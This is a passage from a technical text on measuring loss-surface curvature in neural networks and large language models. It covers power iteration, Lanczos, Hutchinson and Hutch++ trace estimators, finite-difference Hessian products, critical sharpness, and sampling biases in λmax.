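This works because each multiplication by the Hessian scales v's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value comes to dominate. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues in absolute value, each product multiplies the size of the second component relative to the first by |λ₂/λ₁|. Shrinking that relative size a thousandfold takes about 10 products when the ratio is 0.5 and 688 when it is 0.99.

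The eigenvalue estimate converges faster than the vector because its error depends on the squares of the unwanted components. A ratio close to 1 also does less harm to the estimate than to the vector. If λ₁ is positive and λ₂ is 0.99λ₁, any mixture of their eigenvectors gives an estimate within 1% of λ₁.

The starting vector has to be random. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) note in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that any fixed vector is perpendicular to the top eigenvector of some matrices, and for those matrices the iteration never reaches the top eigenvalue.

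A common rule is to stop when the estimate changes by less than a set fraction, such as 1%. This rule can fail badly at the start of a run. Suppose the Hessian of a network with 150 million weights has one eigenvalue of 100 and all the others are 1. A random unit vector typically has a squared component of about 1/150,000,000 along the top eigenvector. Starting from such a vector, the first four estimates are 1.00, 1.01, 40.6 and 99.99. The first two differ by only 0.7%, so the rule would stop there and return a value 99% too low. Since vᵀHv can never exceed λmax when v has length 1, stopping early can only make the estimate too low, never too high.

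It is safer to run at least 20 products and then require a change below 0.1% for several products in a row. The residual ‖Hv − λv‖, where λ is the current estimate, is another check. Some eigenvalue always lies within that distance of λ, though it may not be the top one. A second run from a new random vector makes a false stop less likely.

Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. If the extreme eigenvalues are 5 and −8, the estimate tends to −8. Running the iteration again on H + 8I, whose extreme eigenvalues are 13 and 0, and subtracting 8 from the result gives the top eigenvalue, 5. The second run still needs only Hessian-vector products, since (H + 8I)v = Hv + 8v. However, the shift slows convergence by bringing the ratio of the two largest positive eigenvalues closer to 1. If the second-largest is 4, the ratio rises from 4/5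 to 12/13.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million weights using the Adam optimizer. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the most negative eigenvalues were significantly larger in magnitude than the largest positive ones, after adjusting the Hessian for Adam's separate step size for each weight.

Power iteration doesn't converge if the largest and smallest eigenvalues have equal magnitude and opposite signs. At the saddle point (0, 0) of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. Starting from v = (0.6, 0.8), every estimate is −0.96, so a rule that stops when the estimate stops changing would stop immediately at a number that isn't an eigenvalue. The residual is 0.28 at every step, which shows that the iteration hasn't converged.

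### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method also uses the earlier vectors, which power iteration discards. It finds the largest value of uᵀHu over all unit vectors u that are linear combinations of the starting vector v, Hv, H²v and so on. Power iteration's current vector is one of these combinations, so with the same starting vector and number of Hessian-vector products, the Lanczos estimate of λmax is at least as high, and it still can't exceed the true value.

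The method builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, starting from a random q₁. At step j it does the following:

1. Compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀz.
2. Subtract from z its components along q₁ to qⱼ.
3. Record the remaining length βⱼ = ‖z‖, and set qⱼ₊₁ = z/βⱼ.

After m steps, the α values form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, the β values fill the positions next to the diagonal, and all other entries are zero. A standard eigenvalue routine can find the eigenvalues of T in a fraction of a second when m is in the tens or hundreds. The largest eigenvalue of T estimates λmax and the smallest estimates the most negative eigenvalue of H, so no shift is needed.

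The table shows how many Hessian-vector products each method needs to shrink the unwanted components a thousandfold relative to the top one, for a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues. The numbers in the Lanczos column come from the standard analysis with Chebyshev polynomials. That many products are always enough for some combination of the Lanczos vectors to reach this accuracy.

| λ₂/λ₁ | Power iteration | Lanczos |
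|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 38 |

When the gap between the top two eigenvalues is small, making it 100 times smaller requires about 100 times as much work for power iteration and about 10 times as much for Lanczos.

The disadvantage is sensitivity to rounding. In exact arithmetic, z is already perpendicular to all but the last two vectors, so a program could skip most of the subtractions in step 2 and store only three vectors. In practice, rounding leaves z with a tiny component along the earlier vectors. Once the method has found the top eigenvector, further multiplications amplify this component, as in power iteration, until the same eigenvector enters the set again. T then has two or more eigenvalues near λmax where H has one. These false duplicates don't harm the estimate of λmax, but they inflate a count of the large eigenvalues.

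Reorthogonalization fixes this by carrying out step 2 in full against every stored vector, preferably twice. Meterez and colleagues found that without it, accuracy dropped quickly at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision. Storing the vectors in 16-bit precision also reduced accuracy, while 64-bit was no more accurate than 32-bit. Their runs had 1,200 steps, and the stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, considered full reorthogonalization impractical for large networks and ran far fewer steps. A short run is normally enough to estimate λmax alone, and storing 40 vectors for a network with 10 million weights takes only 1.6 gigabytes.

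### Hutchinson's estimator for the trace

Computing the trace exactly takes one Hessian-vector product per weight, each giving one diagonal entry. Hutchinson's estimator replaces these millions of products with a few that use random vectors, called probes. It computes zᵀHz for each probe z and averages the results. The entries of z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and may be Gaussian, or +1 and −1 with equal probability.

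The estimator's expected value equals the trace, so the estimator is unbiased. The terms Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ with i ≠ j average to zero, as in the derivation of the mean rise under random noise, and only the diagonal of H remains.

The scatter around this value depends on the type of probe. For the mean of s probes,

- Gaussian probes have variance (2/s) × the sum of all squared entries of H, which equals (2/s)Σλᵢ²;
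- ±1 probes have variance (2/s) × the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries only.

With ±1 probes, zᵢ² is always 1, so the diagonal of H contributes exactly the trace to zᵀHz and adds no variance. The remaining terms are 2Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, one for each pair of distinct weights. These terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of zᵀHz is the sum of their variances, 4Hᵢⱼ². If H is diagonal, a single ±1 probe gives the exact trace.

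The Hessian of the two-weight network at (1, 1) is [[1, 1], [1, 1]], so zᵀHz = (z₁ + z₂)². A ±1 probe gives 4 when its two signs agree and 0 when they differ. The mean is 2, the correct trace, though no single probe gives that value. The variance is 4, compared with 8 for Gaussian probes. Epperly and colleagues advise against Gaussian probes for trace estimation and recommend ±1 probes for matrices whose diagonal entries are large relative to the rest. They also describe probes drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of weights. With these probes, the variance of zᵀHz depends only on how far the eigenvalues are from their mean, and here it is 2.

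### How many probes are enough

For Gaussian probes, a relative standard error of ε requires

s = 2Σλᵢ² / (ε²(Σλᵢ)²)

probes. When no eigenvalue is negative, the ratio of the sums is 1 if all the curvature lies in one direction and 1/k if it is spread evenly over k directions. The table applies the formula to the two networks from the previous section and to a third. Network A has one eigenvalue of 100 and B has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. Network C has 10 eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000 of 0.1, which is closer to a trained classifier. Sankar and colleagues observed that the number of outlying large eigenvalues in such networks is about the number of classes.

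| Network | Trace | Probes for 10% error | Probes for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concentrated | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| B, spread out | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| C, mixed | 2,000 | about 5 | about 500 |

With ±1 probes, the number of probes needed also depends on the direction of the eigenvectors. If A's steep direction involves a single weight, its Hessian is diagonal and one probe gives the exact trace. If the direction is spread evenly over millions of weights, the off-diagonal entries account for almost all of the sum of squared entries, and ±1 probes do no better than Gaussian ones.

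These numbers are for one standard error, so about a third of estimates will miss by more. *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) cites a guarantee by Avron and Toledo that 20ε⁻² ln(2/δ) Gaussian probes keep the relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 10% error and 95% probability, this requires about 7,400 probes. The guarantee covers every matrix without negative eigenvalues and is conservative even for A, where 10% equals two standard errors with about 800 probes.

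The spectrum is not known beforehand in practice, so one estimates the standard error as the standard deviation of the probe values divided by √s. With few probes and a concentrated spectrum, this estimate can be too small. A Gaussian probe of A returns 100 times the square of a standard Gaussian variable, which is below the true trace 68% of the time and occasionally far above it. A few probes can therefore all give similar values that are too low. Negative eigenvalues can also bring the trace close to zero while Σλᵢ² stays large, and then no reasonable number of probes gives a small relative error.

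### Hutch++

The probes are wasteful for A and C because a few large eigenvalues cause nearly all the scatter. *Hutch++* (2020) introduced a method that handles the corresponding directions separately. It multiplies H by t random vectors and turns the results into t perpendicular unit vectors, which tend to capture the directions of largest curvature. With t more products, it computes exactly how much these t vectors contribute to the trace. It then applies Hutchinson's estimator to the rest, using s probes from which it has removed any component along the t vectors. The method uses 2t + s products in total.

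For network A, t = 1 and s = 1 give the exact trace with three products. For C, t = 21 and s = 1 keep the root-mean-square error within 1%, by a bound from Epperly and colleagues. This takes 43 products instead of about 500. The method doesn't reduce the number of products for B, which has no dominant directions to remove. For any matrix without negative eigenvalues, reaching a relative error of ε takes at most 5/ε + 7 products, which is 507 for an error of 1%.

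Later versions of Hutch++ leave fewer choices to the user. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) describes one that sets t and s automatically for a chosen tolerance, and *XTrace* (2023) uses every random vector for both purposes. In a test by Epperly and colleagues on a matrix from quantum physics, all the methods performed about equally when the spectrum was nearly flat, and XTrace beat Hutch++ when the eigenvalues fell quickly. The most accurate method in that test, XNysTrace, requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so it suits the Gauss-Newton matrix better than the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the network as linear in its weights.

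### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

The Lanczos run that gives λmax also gives a rough estimate of the whole spectrum of H. Each eigenvalue of T represents a group of eigenvalues of H, and the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of T estimates the share of H's eigenvalues in that group. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature averages these estimates over several random starting vectors and, for plotting, smooths each one into a narrow bell curve. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) used it on networks with more than 10 million weights.

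Meterez and colleagues found that a single starting vector was enough for their language model, and that the number of steps limited the accuracy. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m². Forty steps would then reach eigenvalues about 1,600 times smaller than the largest. Negative eigenvalues reduce this range, because the method resolves both ends of the spectrum before the middle.

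Lanczos runs can also estimate the trace, which saves work. If a run starts from a ±1 vector scaled to length 1, the first recorded number, α₁, multiplied by the number of weights equals the value of one Hutchinson probe. Ten short runs therefore give ten estimates of λmax, the highest of which is the best, and ten probes for the trace.

### Closed-form upper bounds

All of these methods produce estimates, and those for λmax approach it from below. A formula can limit it from above. If the d eigenvalues have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

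λmax ≤ μ + σ√(d − 1).

The mean μ is tr(H)/d and the variance σ² is tr(H²)/d − μ², so the bound needs no individual eigenvalue. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* gives explicit formulas for both traces in terms of the weights and the training data. The formulas hold only for a network with one hidden layer and one output, trained to separate two classes with cross-entropy loss. The hidden units must be linear or use one of four smooth functions (sigmoid, tanh, softplus or GELU), which excludes the common ReLU. The paper sums the loss over the examples, so the bound must be divided by the number of examples to apply to the Hessian of an average loss.

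The bound is exact for the two-weight network at (1, 1), where μ and σ are both 1. In larger networks, how tight it is depends on the spectrum. If A and B each have a million weights, the bound gives 100 for A, which equals its λmax, and 31.6 for B, whose λmax is 1. For networks outside the restricted class, Hutchinson's probes can provide estimates of both traces, since the average of ‖Hz‖² is tr(H²), but the result is only an estimate of an upper bound.

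### A procedure for a network that fits on one machine

In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) presented a PyTorch library that covers most of these methods. It computes the top eigenvalues by power iteration, the trace by Hutchinson's estimator, and the spectrum by stochastic Lanczos quadrature. They used it to study batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from each batch. Removing batch normalization from a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 lowered λmax at the end of training from about 150 to about 100 and also lowered the trace, yet accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.3%. In a 32-layer version, removing it raised the trace from about 2,000 to about 10,000.

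Among newer libraries, pytorch-hessian-eigenthings offers power iteration and Lanczos, and curvlinops represents the Hessian as an object that standard linear algebra routines can multiply with vectors. curvlinops' *Benchmarking linear operators* includes a script that compares the time and memory needed for a matrix-vector product with those needed for a gradient. It also includes a warning that the script's small synthetic example may not reflect how the two compare on real problems.

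The following order works with any of them. The numbers are starting points for a network with up to a few tens of millions of weights.

1. Fix the matrix. Load the weights in 32-bit precision, choose the data sample, and use the average loss. Switch off dropout and data augmentation, which change the loss at random from one pass to the next. Set batch normalization to use its stored statistics, or keep the same batches throughout.
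2. Test the product. Draw two random vectors u and v, and check that uᵀHv and vᵀHu agree to several digits. They should, because H is symmetric. A mismatch often means that some randomness is still on.
3. Run 40 Lanczos steps with full reorthogonalization from a random ±1 vector. Record the largest and smallest eigenvalues of T. Continue until the largest changes by less than 0.1% over ten further steps, and repeat from a second random vector. If only power iteration is available, allow up to 100 products and apply a shift if the answer is negative.
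4. Run 50 Hutchinson probes with ±1 entries, and compute their mean and standard error. If the error is above 5%, estimate how many more probes it would take to reach that level, remembering that halving the error takes four times as many. If the answer runs to several hundred, switch to Hutch++.
5. Report λmax, the smallest eigenvalue, and the trace with its standard error, together with the number of steps and probes, the data sample and the loss.

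Two 50-step Lanczos runs and 50 trace probes require 150 Hessian-vector products. If each product takes about as much compute as two gradients, all 150 on a sample of 10,000 images take as much as 60 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues trained their networks for 180 passes, so a measurement at this accuracy is practical once or twice per training run but not at every step.

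Before using the code on the network of interest, one should test it on a model small enough for an exact answer. The two-weight network at (1, 1) should give λmax = 2 and an average trace estimate of 2. A real network with a few thousand weights is a more demanding test. *Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) used one with 6,782 weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its Hessian has 46 million entries and takes up 184 megabytes. Multiplying H by a vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere gives column j, so 6,782 products give the whole matrix. A standard routine then computes every eigenvalue. The Lanczos value of λmax should match the exact one to at least three digits, and the estimated trace should fall within about three standard errors of the exact trace.

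## Measuring curvature in large language models

The procedure for a single machine requires software that can differentiate the loss twice and enough compute for about 150 Hessian-vector products. Both are hard to get for large language models. Engineers optimize the training software for computing gradients, and several of the shortcuts they use prevent it from computing second derivatives.

### What breaks at scale

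A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Its attention layers compare every token with the others, so N tokens produce tables with N × N entries. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU routine, works through these tables in small blocks and never stores them whole. It includes code for computing the gradient but usually not for differentiating the gradient again, which computing the Hessian requires. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user who tried to compute a GPT model's Hessian got an error message that this derivative "is not implemented".

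Ordinary attention code allows second derivatives, but it stores the attention tables. In *FlashBoB*, Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) tested a single attention layer of GPT-2 Small on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. PyTorch ran out of memory on four sequences of 8,192 tokens. One set of tables for that layer has 3.2 billion entries, or 6.4 GB at 16 bits each, and the second derivatives need several such sets. FlashBoB computes the same derivatives exactly, in blocks, and handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. On complete models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fit in memory. Attention is therefore no longer a fundamental obstacle, though older software still has the problem.

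Splitting the weights across GPUs causes a separate failure. Under fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. PyTorch's documentation for *fully sharded data parallel* states that FSDP does not work with a double backward pass. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) explains that FSDP combines the gradients from different GPUs outside the computation graph and then discards the originals, leaving nothing to differentiate a second time.

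HessFormer, the software that Granziol released, avoids this by placing whole layers on different GPUs and switching FlashAttention off. The graph stays intact, but each GPU is idle most of the time because each layer needs the output of the one before it. Granziol used it on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. He reports that each run took three hours on eight H200 GPUs.

Kalra and colleagues also note that iterative solvers can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and may still not converge. The Lanczos method must keep its earlier vectors to stay accurate, and for 70 billion weights a single vector in 32-bit precision takes up 280 GB. Granziol discarded the older vectors, but in a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, false duplicate eigenvalues had appeared by 25 steps. He therefore recommends fewer than 20 steps and often used 10.

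### Hessian products from two gradients

Finite differences avoid the second differentiation altogether. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, shift the weights a distance r along a unit vector v, compute the gradient, shift them the same distance the other way, and compute it again:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + rv) − ∇L(w − rv)] / 2r.

The method works with both FSDP and FlashAttention because each GPU shifts only its own slice of the weights and everything else is an ordinary gradient computation.

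Stepping both forward and backward along v cancels the largest error term in the estimate of vᵀHv. For the two-weight network at (1, 1), the top eigenvector is v = (1, 1)/√2, and vᵀHv is exactly 2. With r = 0.1, the two-sided formula gives 2.005, while using only the forward step and the gradient at the starting point gives 2.217.

A smaller r reduces the remaining error but increases the effect of rounding. The two gradients become nearly equal, so their difference consists increasingly of rounding errors, which the division by 2r then magnifies. Granziol and Juarev bound the total error by

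(r²/6) A + (u/r) ‖∇L‖, up to a constant in the second term,

where A is the length of the gradient's third derivative along v and u is the relative precision of the number format. The best r is proportional to the cube root of u‖∇L‖/A, and the error at that r is proportional to u^(2/3). If A and ‖∇L‖ are both about 1, this gives the following values.

| Format | Relative precision u | Best step r | Error in Hv |
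|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | about 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁻¹ | about 10⁻² |

A is unknown, so the best step has to be found by experiment. On Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, Granziol and Juarev saw distinct large eigenvalues only for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The usable steps were about ten times smaller than the table suggests for float32.

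The error bound also assumes that the weights move by exactly rv, which can fail in a large model. A unit vector spread over 160 million weights has entries of about 8 × 10⁻⁵, so a step of 10⁻⁵ changes each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a weight of that size rounds back to its original value. This may partly explain why the smallest step failed. A useful check is to subtract the two shifted sets of weights and see whether the result is close to 2rv.

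Each Hessian-vector product takes two gradient computations and a little vector arithmetic. The rest of a Lanczos step added less than 2% to the time. On eight GPUs, a product for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights took 22 seconds with a batch of 80 sequences, while HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch of 32. If each time covers one batch, the newer method processed about ten times as many sequences per second.

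Granziol and Juarev then estimated the spectrum of an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They used 10 Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization, sequences of only 64 tokens, and a step size of r = 10⁻⁴. They saw no obvious rounding artefacts, but a perturbation that small along a unit vector spread over that many weights would shift each one by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, too little to change a typical float32 weight. The run shows that the computation is feasible at this size, but the eigenvalues still need to be checked with other step sizes.

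### Treating each layer separately

Some optimizers and quantization methods treat the Hessian H as block-diagonal, which takes less compute but ignores all interactions between weights in different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption by multiplying H by a random vector v, then by a copy of v with zeros outside one layer. They compared the entries for that layer in the two products, which would be identical if the layers did not interact.

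For Qwen-0.6B, the difference between the approximate and full results averaged 94% of the full result's length. An approximation of all zeros would have an error of 100%. The cosine similarity between the two results averaged 0.31, where 1 means the same direction. Because v is random, the squared error estimates how much of the Hessian the approximation omits, which is about 89% of the sum of squared entries in a typical layer's rows.

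The result for a fine-tuned DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion weights is less convincing. The error was 121% and the average similarity was 0.004. Some similarity should remain, because the full result includes the layer's own contribution and the other contributions are unrelated to it when v is random. Noise in both products would explain why the similarity was near zero. The absolute difference averaged only 0.0044, which is below the error of about 10⁻² expected in bfloat16.

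The approximation leaves the trace unchanged, because the trace depends only on the diagonal, but it can badly underestimate λmax. If each weight of the two-weight network counts as a layer, the two blocks at (1, 1) are each the single number 1. They give the correct trace of 2, but the largest eigenvalue of either block is 1, while the true λmax is 2. With 28 layers and no negative eigenvalues, λmax could be up to 28 times the largest eigenvalue of any one layer's block.

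### Short and long Lanczos runs

Computing a detailed spectrum takes a lot of memory and compute, even for a model with only 150 million weights. In their 1,200-step runs on such a model, Meterez and colleagues stored 750 GB of vectors on 16 H100 GPUs and computed a product over 10 million tokens at each step. Each run therefore processed 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the model's training. If a product takes as much compute as two gradients, a run took about eight times as much compute as training the model. Using 100 million tokens per product made no significant difference. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing 1,200 vectors at the same precision would take about 34 terabytes.

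Meterez and colleagues point out that earlier runs on large models, which used 10 to 20 steps, resolve the tails of the spectrum poorly. By their rule of thumb, m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to λmax/m². That limit is 100 times smaller than the largest eigenvalue for 10 steps, 400 times smaller for 20, and 1.4 million times smaller for 1,200. Eigenvalues below the limit merge into one or a few values near zero.

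A short Lanczos run can still estimate the extreme eigenvalues, because the method finds those first. One can check the estimate of λmax without another Hessian-vector product, since the residual ‖Hv − λv‖ equals the last step's β times the absolute value of the last entry in the matching unit eigenvector of the tridiagonal matrix T.

The trace is much harder to estimate from such a run. The Lanczos estimate is the weighted average of T's eigenvalues multiplied by the number of weights in the model. In Granziol's results for the 70-billion-weight model, the eigenvalue with nearly all the weight in the average was 0.0145 on text from Wikipedia, which implies a trace of about 1 billion. On news articles it was 0.0000011, and the implied trace is about 120,000. The texts differ, but Granziol expects that another random vector would bring the Wikipedia value close to zero as well. An error of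 0.01 is negligible next to eigenvalues in the tens of thousands, but multiplying it by 70 billion gives an error of 700 million in the trace.

Even the smaller estimate is hardly distinguishable from zero. The largest eigenvalue in magnitude in that run was about −72,000, which by itself gives a trace estimate from one Gaussian probe a standard deviation of at least 102,000. On the Wikipedia text, the extreme eigenvalues were about 21,000 and −82,000, so the operator norm was nearly four times λmax.

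The two groups disagree about whether 16-bit precision is enough for the stored vectors. Granziol and Juarev found that bfloat16, which would halve the memory, barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16, another 16-bit format, but they were trying to resolve far smaller eigenvalues, so 16-bit storage may be good enough for λmax but not for the tail.

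### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues dispense with Hessian-vector products and measure how far the weights can move before the loss rises. Let Δθ be the direction of the optimizer's next update, so that a learning rate of η changes the weights to θ − ηΔθ. The critical learning rate ηc is the smallest η for which L(θ − ηΔθ) is greater than L(θ). Critical sharpness is

λc = 2/ηc.

The search for ηc has two stages:

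1. Start from a guess and compute the loss there. If it is below the current loss, double η until the loss exceeds it. Otherwise halve η until the loss falls below it. This leaves an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end.
2. Compute the loss at the midpoint and keep the half that contains the crossing. Repeat until the ends differ by less than about 1/16, and take the middle of the interval.

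Each trial is a forward pass, which computes the loss but not the gradient. The previous ηc is a good starting guess, so each measurement after the first typically takes 5 or 6 passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so six forward passes take about as much as two gradients, or one finite-difference product.

### How critical sharpness relates to λmax

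A quadratic approximation links the two measures. Along the update direction,

L(θ − ηΔθ) ≈ L(θ) − ηΔθᵀg + ½η²ΔθᵀHΔθ,

where g is the gradient. The loss returns to its starting value when the last two terms cancel, at η = 2Δθᵀg / ΔθᵀHΔθ. Dividing 2 by this η gives the directional sharpness:

λdir = ΔθᵀHΔθ / Δθᵀg.

For gradient descent, Δθ = g. If cᵢ is the component of the gradient along the i-th eigenvector of H, then gᵀHg = Σcᵢ²λᵢ and gᵀg = Σcᵢ², so

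λdir = Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ² ≤ λmax.

Directional sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted most heavily toward the directions where the gradient is largest. It equals λmax only when the gradient lies entirely along eigenvectors with the top eigenvalue. For optimizers that scale each weight's step, the same proof applies to the preconditioned Hessian, whose rows and columns include that scaling. The result is only approximate for Adam, because its updates also contain momentum from earlier gradients. Critical sharpness measured in an Adam run therefore approximates the λmax of the preconditioned Hessian and is not comparable to the λmax of the ordinary Hessian.

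The upper limit applies to λdir, not to λc itself, as the two-weight network shows on either side of its valley:

| Weights | λmax | λdir | λc |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1) | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.11 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.90 |

The gradient lies almost exactly along the top eigenvector at both points, so λdir matches λmax. But λc depends on the loss all the way across the valley, which is steeper where the weights are larger. The step from (1, 1.1) leads toward lower curvature, while the step from (1, 0.9) leads toward higher curvature, so λc exceeds λmax at (1, 0.9).

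Poor alignment can produce much larger gaps. Kalra and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 and compared the three measures. When each update used all the training data, λmax rose steadily from early in training, while λdir and λc stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the stability limit of 2/η. Someone tracking only λc would have missed most of the rise in λmax. With smaller batches, all three rose gradually. Kalra and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate reached 40/λmax, which makes λc one twentieth of λmax.

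Negative eigenvalues lower the weighted average, and λc does not show them separately. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found negative curvature throughout the pretraining of models with up to 787 million weights, though its magnitude was smaller than λmax. The search also fails if momentum makes the update point uphill on the current batch, because even the smallest step then raises the loss and ηc is zero.

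*Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) gets a rougher estimate of the curvature along the gradient, λdir = gᵀHg/‖g‖², from a standard line search. Armijo backtracking starts with a large step and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls by at least a fraction c of what the slope predicts. On a quadratic, this happens once the step is below 2(1 − c)/λdir. If the search halves the step each time and rejects at least one step, the accepted step determines λdir to within a factor of 2. In GPT-2 training, λdir rose substantially during the first five updates, so a measurement at the start would have allowed too high a learning rate.

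### Results on OLMo-2

Kalra and colleagues first tested critical sharpness (λc) on a GPT-style model with about 100 million weights, for which they could also compute the preconditioned λmax. Both measures followed the same trends while the learning rate rose, held steady and fell, though λc was somewhat lower than λmax during the steady phase.

They then applied it to public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and then on 50 billion tokens from a more selective mix. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at the start of training and then rose through the rest of both stages. This fits the stability limit, since the learning rate was falling for most of that time and a lower learning rate allows higher curvature.

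The trend is more reliable than the individual values. The original training batches held about 4 million tokens, but Kalra and colleagues used 65,000. They also lacked the state of the Adam optimizer, which determines the update direction. They rebuilt it by computing gradients for 100 steps with the weights fixed, then averaged λc over the next 100 steps. Measuring each checkpoint therefore took far more than six forward passes. Measuring during training avoids this work because the update direction is already available.

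Relative critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which an update computed from loss L₂ increases loss L₁. If L₂ is computed on new training data and L₁ on the original data, a high value means that even small updates on the new data damage what the model learned before.

Kalra and colleagues used relative sharpness to choose a data mixture for further training of OLMo-2. They computed updates on blends of mathematics and the original web data. With mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for the web data was about ten times that for the other tasks. With almost only web data, the values rose for mathematics and two benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). The curves for web data and the other tasks crossed at about 70% web data, the mixture that allowed the largest learning rate before any of the losses increased.

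To test this prediction, Kalra and colleagues trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. GSM8K scores were highest with little web data and a high learning rate, but those settings lowered MMLU scores. The best compromise was a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with about 60% web data, close to the predicted 70%. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the best compromise depends on how much weight each benchmark is given. For the full mix that OLMo-2's developers used, the same analysis suggests 60% web data instead of their 47%, but Kalra and colleagues did not test this by training a model.

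### Choosing a method

The table gives approximate costs in gradient computations on the same data sample, counting each Hessian-vector product as two.

| Method | Cost | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness | 2 | Curvature over a finite step in the update direction | λmax if the update is poorly aligned; the trace; negative eigenvalues |
| Directional sharpness from one product | 2 | A weighted average of eigenvalues at the current weights | The same, and any change in curvature along the step |
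| Lanczos, 10 to 20 steps | 20 to 40 | Estimates of the largest and most negative eigenvalues | Small eigenvalues; a reliable trace |
| Hutchinson's estimator, 50 probes | 100 | The trace, with a standard error | λmax; small systematic errors that the number of weights magnifies |
| Lanczos, 1,200 steps with reorthogonalization | 2,400 | Most of the spectrum, down to about a millionth of λmax | Eigenvalues closer to zero; impractical for models with many billions of weights |

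Critical sharpness and directional sharpness both take little enough compute to measure often during a long training run. Critical sharpness is simpler, because it needs only forward passes and no step size r. A 20-step Lanczos run at a few checkpoints shows whether it still follows the relevant λmax; with Adam, the Lanczos run has to use the preconditioned Hessian. One finite-difference product along the update direction gives λdir as an additional check. If λdir differs greatly from λc, either the loss is far from quadratic over the distance used to measure λc or r is badly chosen, and repeating the product with another r helps to tell which.

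A smaller model from the same family allows a more complete check. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses another estimate of sharpness for models with billions of weights, made by perturbing the weights. On Pythia-14m, which has 14 million weights, the estimate closely followed the true λmax throughout pretraining. Such a test can expose a faulty method or a programming error, but it can't rule out rounding problems that appear only with billions of weights.

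## How data, loss function and learning rate change the measured value

Two accurate sharpness measurements of the same architecture can differ by a factor of hundreds, because the Hessian depends on the data, the exact loss function and the weights, and the learning rate influences which weights training reaches. These differences may be unrelated to performance on new data, so anyone comparing two reported values has to rule out these causes first.

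### The data sample

Researchers often save compute by measuring the Hessian on one mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data. This adds noise to the trace but no bias, because the trace of an average of matrices is the average of their traces. The top eigenvalue, λmax, comes out too high on average. It is a convex function of the matrix, so the λmax of an average of matrices is at most the average of their λmax values.

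Suppose a training set has two examples, whose Hessians are diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2), where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix with zeros elsewhere. Each Hessian has a trace and a λmax of 2. The average of the two Hessians is diag(1, 1), which has a trace of 2 but a λmax of 1. Measuring one example at a time therefore gives the correct trace but twice the correct λmax.

For any data, the top eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is on average at least as large as λmax(H), the top eigenvalue of the full-data Hessian H. Let u be the top eigenvector of H. Averaged over batches, the curvature along u equals λmax(H). Each batch's top eigenvalue is the maximum curvature over all directions, so it is at least as large as that batch's curvature along u, and usually larger. The smallest eigenvalue has the opposite bias, so its batch values are too low on average. Cai and colleagues warn that this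 bias can be substantial, and they estimated the most negative eigenvalue with a stochastic power iteration that targets the full-data value.

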